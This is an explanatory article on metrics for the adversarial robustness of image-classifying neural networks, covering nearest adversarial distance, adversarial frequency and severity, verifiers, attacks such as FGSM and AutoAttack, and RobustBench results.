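# Measuring how robust a neural network is: adversarial frequency, expected distance to the nearest adversarial example, and maximum perturbation bounds

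## What is measured and how the terms are defined

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a neural network keeps its output when someone makes a small change to its input. Most of the research concerns networks that classify images. Such a network can label nearly all its test pictures correctly and still switch to a wrong label after a change too slight for a human to notice. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues took a photograph that a network labelled "automobile" and altered its pixels by at most 3 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The network labelled the result "truck".

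Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of a whole network's robustness, including adversarial frequency, adversarial severity, the mean minimum distance, the maximum perturbation bound and the error share. Most are statistics of the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network labels differently.

### Classifiers, ReLU units and norms

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a grey-scale picture, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel. The network computes a score for each label, the *logit*, and returns the label with the highest logit. Many networks also pass the logits through the *softmax* function, which replaces each logit z with e^z divided by the sum of these exponentials over all labels. The results are positive and add up to one, and people read them as the network's confidence. Softmax never changes which label has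 the highest score, so whether a perturbation changes the label depends only on the differences between logits.

The network computes its logits in layers, some of which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add constants, a linear (strictly, affine) operation. *ReLU* (rectified linear) units between these layers each compute max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network reduces to one linear formula. If the input moves far enough for a unit to switch, a different linear formula applies. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, like a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, and an exact search for adversarial examples may have to check a great many of them.

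A *norm* is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Suppose one pixel in a two-pixel image is brightened by 3 steps and the other is darkened by 4. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is the largest single change, 4. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. ε is the largest change considered, and the inputs within ε of an input x form a "ball" around x, which for two pixels is a square under ℓ∞, a disc under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an ε of 20 on the first scale is about 0.078 on the second.

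### The yes-or-no question

An *adversarial example* for x is an input close to x that the network labels differently. A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether one exists within a given distance ε of x. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in the field's annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a property to check, such as robustness within ε of one image of a handwritten digit. The verifier either proves that the property holds, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

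For each rival label, the verifier compares logits to find the smallest lead that the true label has over the rival anywhere in the ball. If all of these minimum leads are positive, the network is robust at x for that ε, as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) sets out. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), so no known method is fast on every network. *Complete* verifiers compute the exact minimum and always reach a decision if given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Incomplete* verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum instead. If the bound is positive for every rival, the network is proved robust. If any bound is negative, the check is inconclusive, because the network may still be robust.

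Even a definite answer leaves much out. A verifier gives the same "no" at ε = 20 for a network with a single adversarial example at the very edge of the ball and for one that fails after a change of one brightness step. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) gives the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The manufacturer has to decide whether an imperfect network is safe to deploy, so it needs to know how imperfect the network is. The verifier's answer also depends on the chosen ε. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that for any input there is some perturbation size beyond which adversarial examples exist, so a large enough ε makes every network fail.

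Robustness can also be required at every possible input, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues call the global version of robustness in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. This requirement cannot be used to rank useful classifiers, because none of them can meet it. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, attribute this argument to Leino and colleagues.

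### The nearest adversarial distance ρ

The alternative is to drop the fixed ε and ask how small a change can be and still alter the label. Szegedy and colleagues posed this minimisation problem in 2013, and Bastani and colleagues gave the definition that the later measures build on. Say that a network f is (x, ε)-robust if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Then

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }.

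Bastani and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm, but the definition works with any norm. Other authors call ρ the pointwise robustness, minimum adversarial distortion or critical ε. If f fails at some ε, it also fails at every larger one, because the larger ball contains the smaller. So f is robust at x for every ε below ρ and for none above it.

The definition uses an infimum ("inf", the greatest lower bound) rather than a minimum because a smallest successful change may not exist. Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "dark" if its brightness, which can be any real number, is at most 100, and "light" otherwise. For a pixel of brightness 80, an increase of exactly 20 leaves the label unchanged, but any larger increase flips it. There is therefore no smallest increase that flips the label, but the infimum is 20.

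ρ is easy to compute within a region where the network is linear. Suppose the top label of a two-pixel image leads its only rival by 35, and this lead shrinks by 3 for each step the first pixel is darkened and by 4 for each step the second is darkened. Under ℓ∞, darkening both pixels by 5 steps removes 15 + 20 = 35, so ρ = 5. Under ℓ1, the smallest change darkens only the second pixel, by 8.75 steps, so ρ = 8.75. Under ℓ2, the smallest change darkens the first pixel by 4.2 steps and the second by 5.6, so ρ = 7. In a real network, this calculation holds only up to the boundary of the linear region, where the slopes change, and the nearest adversarial example may lie several regions away.

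Computing ρ exactly is therefore as hard as verification, and even a guaranteed approximation is hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for ℓ1 changes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true value unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons.

ρ concerns a switch to *any* other label. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) separates this untargeted case from the targeted one, in which the attacker wants a particular label; ρ is the smallest of the targeted distances. A perturbation larger than ρ does not always change the label. For example, a picture may have an adversarial example at distance 5 and keep its label under most perturbations of size 50. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the upper bound on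 robustness as a distance at or beyond which every perturbation causes an error, but this does not hold in general.

### Upper and lower bounds

Since ρ is so hard to compute, most published values are estimates, and the method fixes the direction in which they err.

An *attack* is a search for adversarial examples. If it succeeds at distance d, then ρ is at most d. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, distinguish attacks that look for the worst error within a given ε from attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. Either kind can estimate ρ, because a fixed-ε attack can be repeated with different values of ε. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does this by halving ε after a success, doubling it after a failure, and stopping once the change in ε falls below 0.00001. The same paper also searches with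 a verifier instead of an attack, doubling ε after a proof and halving it otherwise. This second search gives a *certified radius* r, a proven lower bound on ρ.

The true ρ thus lies between the certified radius and the attack's estimate, and may equal either. An overestimate of ρ can make a count of vulnerable inputs too low, and an underestimate can make it too high. Suppose ε = 20. If an input has ρ = 18 but the attack finds nothing closer than 23, the attack-based count misses it. If another input has ρ = 26 but the verifier can certify only 14, a count that treats every unproven input as vulnerable wrongly includes it. The share of inputs with ρ at most ε is therefore at least the attack's figure and at most the certificate's figure. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise treats robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every change up to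 ε, as a value inside an interval that better verification narrows.

The width of the interval depends on the network and the tools. On a small network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that one strong attack came within 12% of the optimum. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared certified radii with exact values, also on small MNIST networks, and in one ℓ∞ case the best certified radius was less than half of the true distance. Both comparisons needed networks small enough for an exact answer, so they are weak evidence about large ones.

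Very close to the boundary, even an "exact" ρ is slightly imprecise, because verifiers usually reason about real numbers while computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed counterexamples to break the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to lie strictly inside the permitted region. If its outputs miss the required condition by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer refutes another tool's proof.

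### Conventions that change the figures

Published figures for the same network can also differ because their authors count differently. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature. Write c(x) for the true label of x:

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | ρ when the network already mislabels x |
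|---|---|---|
| Label change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | distance to the nearest other label, which may be the correct one |
| Wrong label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0 |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0 |

The definitions agree if the network labels x correctly and no change within ε alters what the picture truly shows. They can differ when someone alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8 and the network returns "8". The network has then failed under the label-change and wrong-label definitions, but not under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region for this reason, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that one can rarely measure it, since nobody has true labels for the perturbed pictures. In practice the choice is between label change, which Bastani and colleagues use, and wrong label.

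That choice matters most for inputs that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* leaves these out by defining robustness only for correct predictions. Cinà and colleagues count them as failures, so their robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals ordinary accuracy. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) assigns them a distance of zero.

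The treatment of mislabelled inputs can noticeably change the results. Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 100 test inputs, and an attack within ε succeeds on 27 of the other 90. The share of vulnerable inputs is 27/90, or 30%, if the 10 are excluded, and 37/100, or 37%, if they count as failures. Under label change, they count only if the attack can move them to another label; if it can do so for 8 of them, the share is 35/100, or 35%. If the 90 correctly labelled inputs have an average ρ of 20, including the other ten as zeros lowers the average to 18.

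Researchers must also choose what distance to record when an attack fails, because a failure puts no upper bound on ρ. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* sets the distance to infinity. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the plan for a competition between attacks and defences, use the distance to a uniform grey image. Both works report medians, which a few extreme values barely change, whereas one infinite distance would make an average infinite.

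### Two networks

Consider two networks, A and B, and ten test inputs that both classify correctly. Suppose that a complete verifier has computed every ρ exactly, in the ℓ∞ norm and in steps on the 0–255 scale, so that neither the conventions nor the direction of error makes any difference. In ascending order, the values are:

| Network | ρ for the ten inputs |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 19, 22, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 43 |
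| B | 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 21, 22, 23, 24 |

Changing one input by about two brightness steps is enough to alter A's label, while B keeps its label on every input until the change reaches 15 steps. But A keeps its label on several inputs under changes of 25 steps, and B does so on none. At ε = 20, neither network is robust on all ten inputs, so that test doesn't show which is more robust.

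## Adversarial frequency at a fixed perturbation size

Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose label someone can alter with a change of size at most ε. Bastani and colleagues define it as

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ],

where the probability is over inputs x from the distribution that the network faces. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so they estimate φ by counting over a set X of test inputs:

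φ̂(f, ε, X) = (number of x in X with ρ(f, x) ≤ ε) / (number of inputs in X).

Three of network A's ten distances (2, 4 and 19) are at most 20, so its adversarial frequency at ε = 20 is 30%. Network B has five such distances (15 to 19), so its frequency is 50%. At ε = 10, A's frequency is 20% and B's is 0%. By this measure, A is more robust than B at ε = 20 but less robust at ε = 10.

### The case for counting failures

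Bastani and colleagues also define adversarial severity, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among the inputs that fail. They call frequency "typically the more important metric" because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and they use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

One example is a security team assessing a login system based on face recognition. Suppose attackers can alter each pixel by up to 20 steps before anyone notices. The team then needs to know φ(20), the fraction of photographs that attackers can turn into a false match within that limit. A photograph that fails at 2 steps is no more useful to these attackers than one that fails at 19, and any photograph that fails only above 20 steps is safe from them.

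*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main leaderboard, also begins by fixing the set of changes an attacker may make to a picture, chosen so that its true label stays the same. It then reports robust accuracy, which anyone who understands ordinary accuracy can interpret.

Counting also takes comparatively little computation, because it needs only one decision per input. An attack can stop at the first adversarial example it finds within ε, without looking for the nearest one. A verifier has to check only one value of ε for each input, whereas a search for ρ would run the verifier many times.

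### Computing ρ with a linear program

Bastani and colleagues estimate ρ for each input, which is more than a count at one ε requires, but gives the frequency at every ε. Their method expresses the network as a system of constraints and finds the input closest to x that satisfies the system with a different label.

The outputs of each layer become variables. A linear layer contributes one equation per unit, which sets the unit's output equal to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU unit with input u and output v contributes a *disjunction*, a choice between two conditions:

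(u < 0 and v = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and v = u).

Convolutional layers, like other linear layers, produce equations. Max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, produce disjunctions. The last inequalities require the logit of a chosen target label to be at least as high as every other logit. An input satisfies the whole system exactly when the network gives it the target label or the target ties for the highest logit. The distance to that label is the smallest ε at which the system has a solution with every pixel within ε of its original value. ρ is the smallest of these distances over all labels other than the input's original one.

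The disjunctions make this problem hard because the ReLU modes can combine in many ways. Integer programming can search the combinations exactly on small networks. Bastani and colleagues avoid the search by running the network on x, noting which mode each ReLU unit is in, and keeping only that half of its disjunction. The remaining constraints are all linear and describe the region around x where the network follows one linear formula. Minimising the largest pixel change under these constraints is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently.

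The program still contains an inequality for every ReLU unit, although few of them affect the answer. In the paper's small example network, six of the eight hidden units add nothing to the boundary of the region. Bastani and colleagues therefore first solve the program with only the equations. They then add the inequalities that the solution violates and solve again, repeating until it violates none. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution that satisfies all of them is also the optimum of the full program. On LeNet, a small convolutional network, adding constraints lazily cut the time for one image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

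They save further time by trying only one target, the label with the second-highest logit at x. With ten labels, they solve one linear program per image instead of nine.

As with any attack, the result is an upper bound on ρ. The nearest adversarial example may lie outside the linear region or carry a third label. Take a picture with a single pixel of brightness x = 80 and a network with one ReLU unit, in which the top label leads its rival by

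24 + (x − 80) − 18 · max(x − 90, 0).

At x = 80 the unit outputs zero. While it does, brightening the pixel increases the lead and darkening it reduces the lead by 1 per step, so the linear program returns a distance of 24. But the unit switches on above a brightness of 90, where the lead has risen to 34. The lead then falls by 17 per step and reaches zero at 92. The true ρ is therefore 12, and a count at ε = 20 based on the linear program would wrongly treat this input as robust. If the linear region contains no input with the target label, the linear program has no solution and the input also counts as robust.

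When two attacks disagree about a network, the higher frequency is closer to the truth, since an attack can only undercount failures.

### Overfitting to an attack

Bastani and colleagues compared their linear program with the attack that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013. That attack uses L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise the network's loss for the target label plus a constant c times the size of the change. The loss is small when the network favours the target label. A line search finds a suitable c. Both attacks targeted the network's second-ranked label, on a LeNet trained on MNIST, with ε = 20 on the 0–255 scale.

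On the 10,000 test images, the linear program found adversarial examples for 715 (a frequency of 7.15%) and the L-BFGS attack for 132 (1.32%). A third method, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), computes in one step whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. It found only one adversarial example. Using FGSM alone would therefore have given a frequency of 0.01%, when the true frequency was at least 7.15%.

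They then tried to make LeNet more robust by *fine-tuning*. They computed adversarial examples for the training images, added them to the training set and continued training at a reduced rate, for one or two rounds. One pair of networks used examples from the L-BFGS attack and another pair used examples from the linear program. Both attacks then measured all of the networks:

| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
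|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples cut the adversarial frequency measured with L-BFGS by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%. The linear program still found adversarial examples for 6.97% of the images, almost as many as before. The network had become resistant to the examples that L-BFGS finds, but most of the others remained. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training data. Overfitting can also reverse a comparison between networks. The network trained for two rounds on L-BFGS examples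 is the best in the table when measured with L-BFGS, but it is well behind both networks trained on linear-program examples when measured with the linear program.

At the time, researchers commonly generated adversarial examples with one algorithm, trained on them, and then used the same algorithm to show that robustness had improved. The experiment is good evidence that this procedure can mislead, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on linear-program examples works, because the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% was measured with the same attack that supplied the training examples. In the L-BFGS column, which is an independent check, the frequency fell from 1.32% to 1.12%, a difference of 20 images. Besides the algorithm, the two sets of training examples differed in how far the target label had to lead, a requirement meant to keep the examples adversarial after rounding to whole brightness values.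 The required lead was 3.0 for the linear program but only 0.15 for L-BFGS, which found far fewer examples with a larger lead.

The method also scaled to Network-in-Network, a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds. The network had a test accuracy of 91.31% and an adversarial frequency of 61.5% at ε = 20, which one round of fine-tuning lowered only to 59.6%. The 61.5% figure was probably a large underestimate. RobustBench's late-2020 leaderboard includes a different CIFAR-10 network, with no defence, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0.00% under stronger attacks at ε = 8, less than half the perturbation size.

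### AutoAttack

Later researchers mostly report robust accuracy, which also counts an input as a failure if the network mislabels it without any perturbation. If an attack misses adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

The size of the error depends on the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a defended CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 62.29% under FGSM and 49.10% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test. Both attacks used ε = 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

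Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the usual attack at the time, often failed for avoidable reasons. PGD takes repeated steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves back into the ball of size ε whenever a step leaves it. The user has to choose the step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The loss is usually cross-entropy. When the network is almost certain of its label, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

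A network can therefore appear robust only because its logits are large. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged but pushes the softmax confidence towards 100%. Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no label, the same attack found many more adversarial examples.

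Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and at fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point it has found. Croce and Hein also introduced a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the *difference of logits ratio*:

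−(logit of the true label − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the true label first, this is −3/6 = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 1,000 doesn't change it. It is positive only when a wrong label has the largest logit.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at each of nine rival labels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs from up to 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four, because a defence that blocks one kind of search may still fail against another.

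Croce and Hein applied this procedure to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test that every new defence should pass, but do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, it has separate rankings for ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it uses ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The organisers run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting submitted results.

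On the late-2020 leaderboard, four published defences for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 2%. One of them had 0.00%, the same as the undefended network. The best entry reached 65.87%.

When the test is fixed, researchers may keep whatever defeats AutoAttack, which is the kind of overfitting that Bastani and colleagues had found. Croce and colleagues guard against this by restricting which networks can enter the leaderboard. They exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These features tend to stop standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They also flag results that look unreliable and invite *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against one specific defence. If another attack does better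 than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists its figure as the best known robust accuracy.

For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks in the paper, the best known figure is 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's. This is reassuring, though each additional attack came from the researchers who built the network. Others have tried to improve the ensemble itself. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles combinations from AutoAttack's component attacks, whereas Croce and Hein chose their combination by hand.

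Smaller departures from the protocol also affect comparisons. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a quarter of the images and omits FAB, and its figures are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Neighbouring leaderboard entries can differ by less than that.

### Current figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on these four RobustBench lists. The table gives the best entry on each list. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly labelled inputs on which AutoAttack fooled the network.

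| Data set and threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct inputs fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 has thus risen by about 9 percentage points since late 2020, but progress on the leaderboard appears to have slowed, because Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 networks on the main CIFAR-10 list are on average 12 points less accurate on these images than the best undefended network, and the leading entry is 5.9 points less accurate. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this loss, so Bunzel reports both accuracies side by side without combining them.

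All four leading entries use a technique that *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced. It takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of each internal signal around its average. Within the suppressed range the signal is constant and its gradient is zero, which could hinder an attack that follows gradients. AutoAttack's gradient-free search therefore matters more than usual for these entries, and independent adaptive attacks would be especially informative.

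Proven figures are much lower. *Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that the network keeps the correct label throughout the ball, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents a training method called AD-CERT, which combines two aims. The network learns to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network on attacked images, and it also learns to keep the range of values that each unit can take small enough for a verifier to handle. The paper compares AD-CERT with earlier methods, including SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLU units. All the thresholds are in the ℓ∞ norm:

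| Data set and threshold | AD-CERT, certified | AD-CERT, under AutoAttack | SortNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 18.18% |

Robustness on MNIST has clearly improved since 2016, when Bastani and colleagues could make their original LeNet misclassify at least 7.15% of images with changes of 20 brightness steps. An AD-CERT network is provably correct on 98.53% of images under any change of up to 25.5 steps.

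On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified figure in the comparison is 40.39% and the best leaderboard figure is 75.28%. These figures belong to different networks, so the gap between them does not measure the uncertainty about either one. For the AD-CERT network at the same perturbation size, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. Its teacher reaches 41.99% under AutoAttack, but that higher figure rests on the failure of the attacks tried so far. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so the teacher's certified accuracy was estimated at about 0%.

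### What a single ε leaves out

The adversarial frequency at one ε doesn't show how many inputs fail at smaller or larger values. At ε = 20, network A has a lower frequency than B (30% against 50%), even though two of A's inputs fail after changes of only 2 and 4 steps. B's other inputs are all close to failing, so raising ε to 24 doubles its frequency to 100%, while A's rises only to 40%.

Published figures also depend heavily on the threshold. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD examples have a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The ranking of training methods can also change with the threshold. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than SortNet's at 2/255 but nearly 5 points lower at 8/255. Researchers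 usually train a separate network for each threshold, so these figures compare methods and do not show how one network behaves as ε grows.

Defenders of the measure reply that the threat model determines ε. If attackers can change each pixel by at most 20 steps, A has three failures, and it doesn't matter that two of them occur at 2 and 4 steps or how B behaves at 24. This reply is correct when such a limit exists, and φ(20) is then the right number to compare.

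The standard thresholds are based on what should leave the true label unchanged, not on any known limit on attackers. Croce and colleagues take theirs from earlier literature because changes of that size should not alter the label. Bastani and colleagues similarly justify theirs by changes too small to affect how a person classifies the picture, yet they use 20 steps on CIFAR-10 where RobustBench uses 8. This criterion sets only an upper limit on the threshold. If both 10 and 20 steps leave the true label intact, it gives no reason to prefer the ranking at 20, where A wins, to the ranking at 10, where B does.

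Repeating the count at several thresholds partly remedies this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack at several values of ε on 1,024 images per network. Each additional value requires another run of the attacks, but the results show whether the network that is better at one threshold is also better at the others.

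## The expected distance to the nearest adversarial example

The *mean minimum distance* is the expected value of ρ(f, x) over the inputs that a network faces. Researchers estimate it by averaging ρ over a set of test inputs, and a larger value means a more robust network. Counting failures at several thresholds shows how robustness changes with ε, but the mean minimum distance doesn't require choosing thresholds. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues call it the average minimum distortion in *Robustness Margin*, and note that other papers use "average verified bound" or "mean minimum adversarial distortion".

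Kielhöfer and colleagues object to robust accuracy partly because choosing a sensible ε takes expert knowledge. Adversarial frequency also counts all failures within ε equally, however near they are. If retraining raised network A's smallest distance from 2 to 18, its frequency at ε = 20 would stay the same, but its mean distance would rise from 25.0 to 26.6.

How much the choice of ε matters depends on the networks. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked CIFAR-10 networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.9485, where 1 means an identical order, so changing the threshold changed the order only slightly.

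### From average distortion to a competition score

Averages of distance are older than adversarial frequency. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the average distortion of the adversarial examples that their attack found. They used the ℓ2 norm, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, note, and divided by the number of pixels n under the square root:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ).

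This is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which makes pictures of different resolutions comparable.

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced the attack DeepFool together with a normalised average. They divided the length of each perturbation r(x) by the length of the image itself:

average over x of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

The ratio is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. But two images with ρ = 5 and lengths of 50 and 100 contribute 0.10 and 0.05 respectively, so a bright picture counts as less robust than a dark one at the same distance from an adversarial example.

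Brendel and colleagues scored networks by distance in their 2018 competition, the Adversarial Vision Challenge. The networks classified small photographs into 200 classes. For each photograph, the organisers took the smallest ℓ2 change with which any of the five best attacks made the network misclassify it, and a network's score was the median of these distances. Each distance was an upper bound on ρ, and probably a loose one, because the attacks received only the network's predicted label and could query the network at most 1,000 times per photograph.

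More than 60 teams took part, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) presents the winning defence, which finished 11.41% ahead of the runner-up. That paper calls the score a mean distance, although the organisers' rules specify a median.

### Mean, median and severity

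Adversarial severity, the second measure that Bastani and colleagues propose, averages only over the inputs that fail at a threshold ε:

μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ].

They leave out the other inputs because, in their view, the exact distance no longer matters once a network is robust up to ε. For the two example networks, the three averages are:

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
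| Mean of all ten distances | 25.0 | 19.6 |
| Median of all ten distances | 27.5 | 20 |
| Severity at ε = 20 | (2 + 4 + 19)/3 = 8.3 | (15 + 16 + 17 + 18 + 19)/5 = 17 |

All three are distances, so larger is better. A has the better mean and median because several of its inputs are far from any adversarial example, but B has the better severity because its failures need larger changes.

A few large distances can raise the mean even when other inputs have adversarial examples close by. If the distance for A's most robust input rose from 43 to 143, the mean would rise from 25 to 35, but the network would be no safer on the inputs with distances of 2 and 4. Kielhöfer and colleagues object more generally that the mean is a poor guide to any individual input when the distances vary widely or include outliers.

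Such outliers do not affect the median. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* adds that the median has a direct meaning, as the perturbation size at which the network's accuracy has fallen to 50%. But the median is also insensitive to the worst cases. A's median would still be 27.5 if the distances of 2 and 4 shrank to 0.1, so it is of little use to someone who worries about inputs that fail after a tiny change.

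Papers define "severity" differently. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, cite Bastani and colleagues for the term but define it as the expected distance over all inputs, with no ε. A's "severity" is 25.0 under that definition and 8.3 under the original. Bastani and colleagues' own wording can also mislead. A smaller μ is worse, so a network they describe as having "low adversarial severity" has a large μ, because its adversarial examples lie about ε away.

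### Why severity can fall when a network improves

Suppose that retraining moves A's input at 19 to 21 and changes nothing else. A is now more robust, and its frequency at ε = 20 correctly falls from 30% to 20%. But its severity drops from 8.3 to (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which wrongly suggests that A has become much less robust. Severity drops because the average no longer includes the improved input and covers only the two worst ones.

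An average that keeps every input avoids this. Replace each distance above ε by ε itself and take the mean of min(ρ, ε). This capped mean can never fall when a distance grows. For A it is (2 + 4 + 19 + 7 × 20)/10 = 16.5 before the improvement and 16.6 after it. It combines frequency and severity in one number:

E[min(ρ, ε)] = ε − φ(ε) · (ε − μ(ε)).

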